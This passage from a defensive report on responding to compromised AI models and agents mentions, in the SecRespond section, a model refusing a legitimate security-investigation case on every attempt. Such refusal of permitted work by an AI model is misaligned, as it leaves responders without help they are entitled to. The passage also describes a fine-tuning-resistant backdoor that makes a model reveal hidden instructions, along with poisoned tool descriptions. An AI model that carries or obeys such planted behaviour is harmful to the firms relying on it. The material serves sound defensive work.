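In this case, the urgent task in the first hour is to halt fine-tuning, because another training run could add an eighth affected model. The firm then withdraws all seven models, or at least removes their access to tools. There is no infected laptop to isolate, and the credentials at risk are those that the models' tools could reach.

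Good performance after fine-tuning is no reason to keep a model derived from a compromised one. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor, triggered by input length, that makes a model reveal its hidden instructions. The backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model's accuracy on that task was 91.55 per cent, compared with 91.68 per cent for one fine-tuned from a clean base. If each attempt had an independent 40 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would have a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

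The firm's own training records should identify the descendants, but models from a hub are harder to trace. According to *modelDNA* (2026), Hugging Face's field for naming a model's parent is optional and unverified, and an earlier study found that more than 60 per cent of models there had no documented parent. *modelDNA* looks for family relationships by comparing samples of the weights. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) compares the knowledge encoded in a parent model with what the supposed child kept or lost.

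Either method could find an undocumented relative, but neither could prove that it inherited the backdoor. *modelDNA* also prioritizes avoiding false accusations over finding every descendant. That suits a dispute over who copied whose model, but responders would rather examine a clean model than miss a backdoored one.

Reviewing the models' outputs is the largest job. If the seven models have given 40,000 answers in 90 days, reading them at one minute each would take 667 hours. If 1,200 of those answers went into the firm's products, reviewers could read those first in 20 hours. Meanwhile, the developers can repeat the fine-tuning on a different base model, which is usually a better use of their time than trying to clean the weights.

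### Tests before return to service

No standard sets pass marks for returning an agent to service after a compromise, so the figures below are only a reasonable starting point for the invented firm.

| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Try every old credential | All 80 fail |
| Compare settings, hooks, instruction files and tool descriptions with approved copies | Every file matches, or a named person has approved the difference |
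| Start the agent 20 times with fake keys on the machine, including after a reboot, a settings sync and a restored backup | No unexplained process or connection, and nobody uses the fake keys |
| Give the agent the saved attack text 300 times in an isolated workspace | A control outside the model blocks every harmful action |
| Run a fixed set of ordinary tasks | The agent completes as many as before |
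| For a replacement model, check its origin and try any known trigger and its variants | Different origin, no sign of the planted behaviour |

The repeated starts catch components that come back. Matsuoka recommends testing across restarts, synchronised profiles and restored backups, because a rebuilt agent can pick up the malicious settings again from another machine. Matsuoka also advises rebuilding an agent's memory from records whose origin is known instead of restoring the whole old database.

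If 300 trials of the attack text produce no harmful action, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent for that text in that set-up. The firm should not count a refusal by the model as a pass because, as Matsuoka points out, a refusal is unreliable when the attacker may have compromised the model or its context. Blocking an outgoing connection works whether or not the model refuses.

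The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a gradual return to service, with closer monitoring and management approval at key stages. In the invented firm, three of the nine developers could get their agents back first and use them for a day with approval prompts and read-only tools. Someone who isn't waiting for an agent should approve the next stage.

### AIR: response rules inside the agent

Agents could in principle carry out some of these steps themselves. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system of rules that an agent checks while it works. Each rule names the tool that activates it, describes in plain English what counts as an incident, and gives the remedy. In one example, after running Python code, the agent checks whether a sensitive file has been copied to an unprotected folder, deletes the copy if so, and confirms that no others remain. AIR then ends the task and has the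 agent write a new rule that blocks similar plans.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 in agents that write code, control a simulated household robot or use a web browser. The coding agent received 750 risky tasks and caused 567 incidents, of which AIR detected 542 (96 per cent). Installing untrusted software was the category most like a supply-chain compromise. AIR detected all 28 of those incidents, reversed them and wrote rules that prevented a repeat. On the coding tasks, the check took about seven seconds and the remedy about ten.

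These scores are limited evidence about recovery because the researchers did not measure it in 18 of the 25 categories of coding task, which account for 445 of the 567 incidents. They considered the harm in those categories irreversible, as when a secret file is posted online. A system that acts after the tool call can't undo the first theft, though it can prevent the next one.

AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, but none of these were coding tasks, and the browser agent failed 27 of its 35 even without false alarms. The checks made safe tasks take 40 to 44 per cent longer. When GPT-5 rather than the researchers wrote the rules, detection on coding tasks fell to about 85 per cent. Some of its rules were too narrow, and some required impossible remedies, such as restoring a deleted file.

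A more basic weakness is that AIR's rules activate only after a tool call, so it would miss an MCP server that steals passwords at launch. It also relies on the agent to judge its own actions, and an agent following a poisoned tool description may judge them wrongly. AIR might still be a useful extra alarm, but the decision to disconnect a machine should not depend on it.

### SecRespond: AI models as responders

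An AI model that investigates from outside the affected system avoids that conflict. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on ten servers that the researchers had attacked using patterns from 372 real compromises. They designed the attacks so that only 30 to 40 per cent of the attacker's actions would cause an alert from a security product. Each model received the alerts and a frozen copy of the disk, and had to write reports on what had happened and a plan for fixing it.

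Security experts broke the ten cases into 280 checkpoints, and three of the tested models, including Claude Opus 4.7, graded the reports. None of the three showed noticeable bias towards its own model family, and their scores closely matched those of a human expert who graded a sample without seeing them. Claude Opus 4.7 did best overall, with 79 per cent for detection and 66 per cent for planning, but no model found and fixed everything on any server.

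The most relevant case here is a server with a malicious npm package that stole credentials and spread like a worm. The 22 models that produced a report averaged 58 per cent for detection and 41 per cent for planning. Claude Opus 4.7 refused this case on every attempt. Hosted models also refused requests from Hugging Face during its investigation.

Across all the servers, the plans usually began with the right action, such as deleting a malicious file, but then stopped too early, often omitting steps to replace the stolen credentials or confirm that normal services still worked. The models also missed many of the hidden changes that let an attacker return. They scored an average of 59 per cent for detecting these changes, compared with 2 per cent for a conventional disk scanner.

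The researchers then gave some of the models a written routine, based on a real response team's work, that contained no facts about the ten cases. GPT-5.4's planning score on one server rose from 26 to 83 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7's score for planning the removal of hidden changes rose from 49 to 75. But GLM-5.1 detected less on two servers with the routine than without it. Wang and colleagues think it probably stopped looking after checking the places the routine listed.

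This is the most direct evidence that a written procedure improves incident response, but the responders were AI models that wrote plans without carrying them out. The cases included no downloaded models, MCP servers or developers' laptops. The benchmark also left out newer models such as Claude Fable 5, which may do considerably better. For now, a firm could reasonably let a model search the evidence and draft the plan if a person checks the credentials and the proof that the repair worked, the two things the tested models most often forgot.

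### Which steps have evidence behind them

Real incidents support the steps on credentials and leftovers. LiteLLM's second breach happened because nobody revoked a key, and in several of the 2025 and 2026 attacks, deleting the component left hooks, scripts or false addresses behind. The forensic work on OpenClaw supports saving an agent's records before wiping or restarting anything. The experiment in *MetaBackdoor* supports treating descendants as suspect, though it tested only one task of this kind.

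Much of the rest is expert advice. Matsuoka ran no experiments, and the Coalition for Secure AI reports no trial of its role table or its gradual return to service. Dehghantanha and Homayoun base their checklists on a literature review. The advice is mostly sensible and easy to follow, but it doesn't show, for example, how long an agent should stay under closer monitoring or how many test runs are enough.

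A firm could collect some evidence of its own in an afternoon. It could put a harmless MCP server on nine laptops, give one team the general plan and another the same plan with the AI steps added, and measure how long each team takes to contain the server and how many of the 80 credentials it forgets. Two teams are too few for a reliable conclusion, but the exercise would soon reveal a missing contact or a stop button that doesn't work.

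### An annex or a stand-alone plan

A separate plan for AI incidents could slow responders down. At 10:00, the team in the invented case knows only that a program steals passwords. With two plans, someone has to decide which one applies before anyone acts. If the team starts with the general plan and switches to the AI plan at 10:30, it has to work out which steps it has already done. Two plans also mean two contact lists, and one will probably be out of date.

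An annex to the general plan avoids most of this. The team starts with the general plan and opens the annex if an affected machine ran an AI agent, an MCP server or a downloaded model, or if nobody knows whether it did. In the invented case, the annex would add four tasks to the first hour: blocking the server's launch command, saving the agents' records, revoking the 27 AI credentials and deciding which agents to stop. Everything else on the timeline comes from the general plan.

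Microsoft gives some support to this arrangement. It argues that responders to AI incidents can no longer rely on tracing a failure to one line of code and proving the fix by repeating the same input, but that most fundamentals of incident response still hold, including prioritising containment and communicating openly.

The annex should be short, perhaps one page each for models, MCP servers and development environments. Its last step should be to ask what else the component could have changed, because GLM-5.1's results suggest that a checklist can make an investigator stop too soon. People under pressure may well do the same.

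A longer, separate document makes sense for a company that trains or hosts models. An incident with backdoored weights may involve no infected machine, and the people who can halt training or rebuild models derived from those weights may never have worked with the security team. The document should still use the same incident commander, contacts and severity levels as the company's general incident response plan, because the folder with the backdoored weights may also contain a file that steals passwords.
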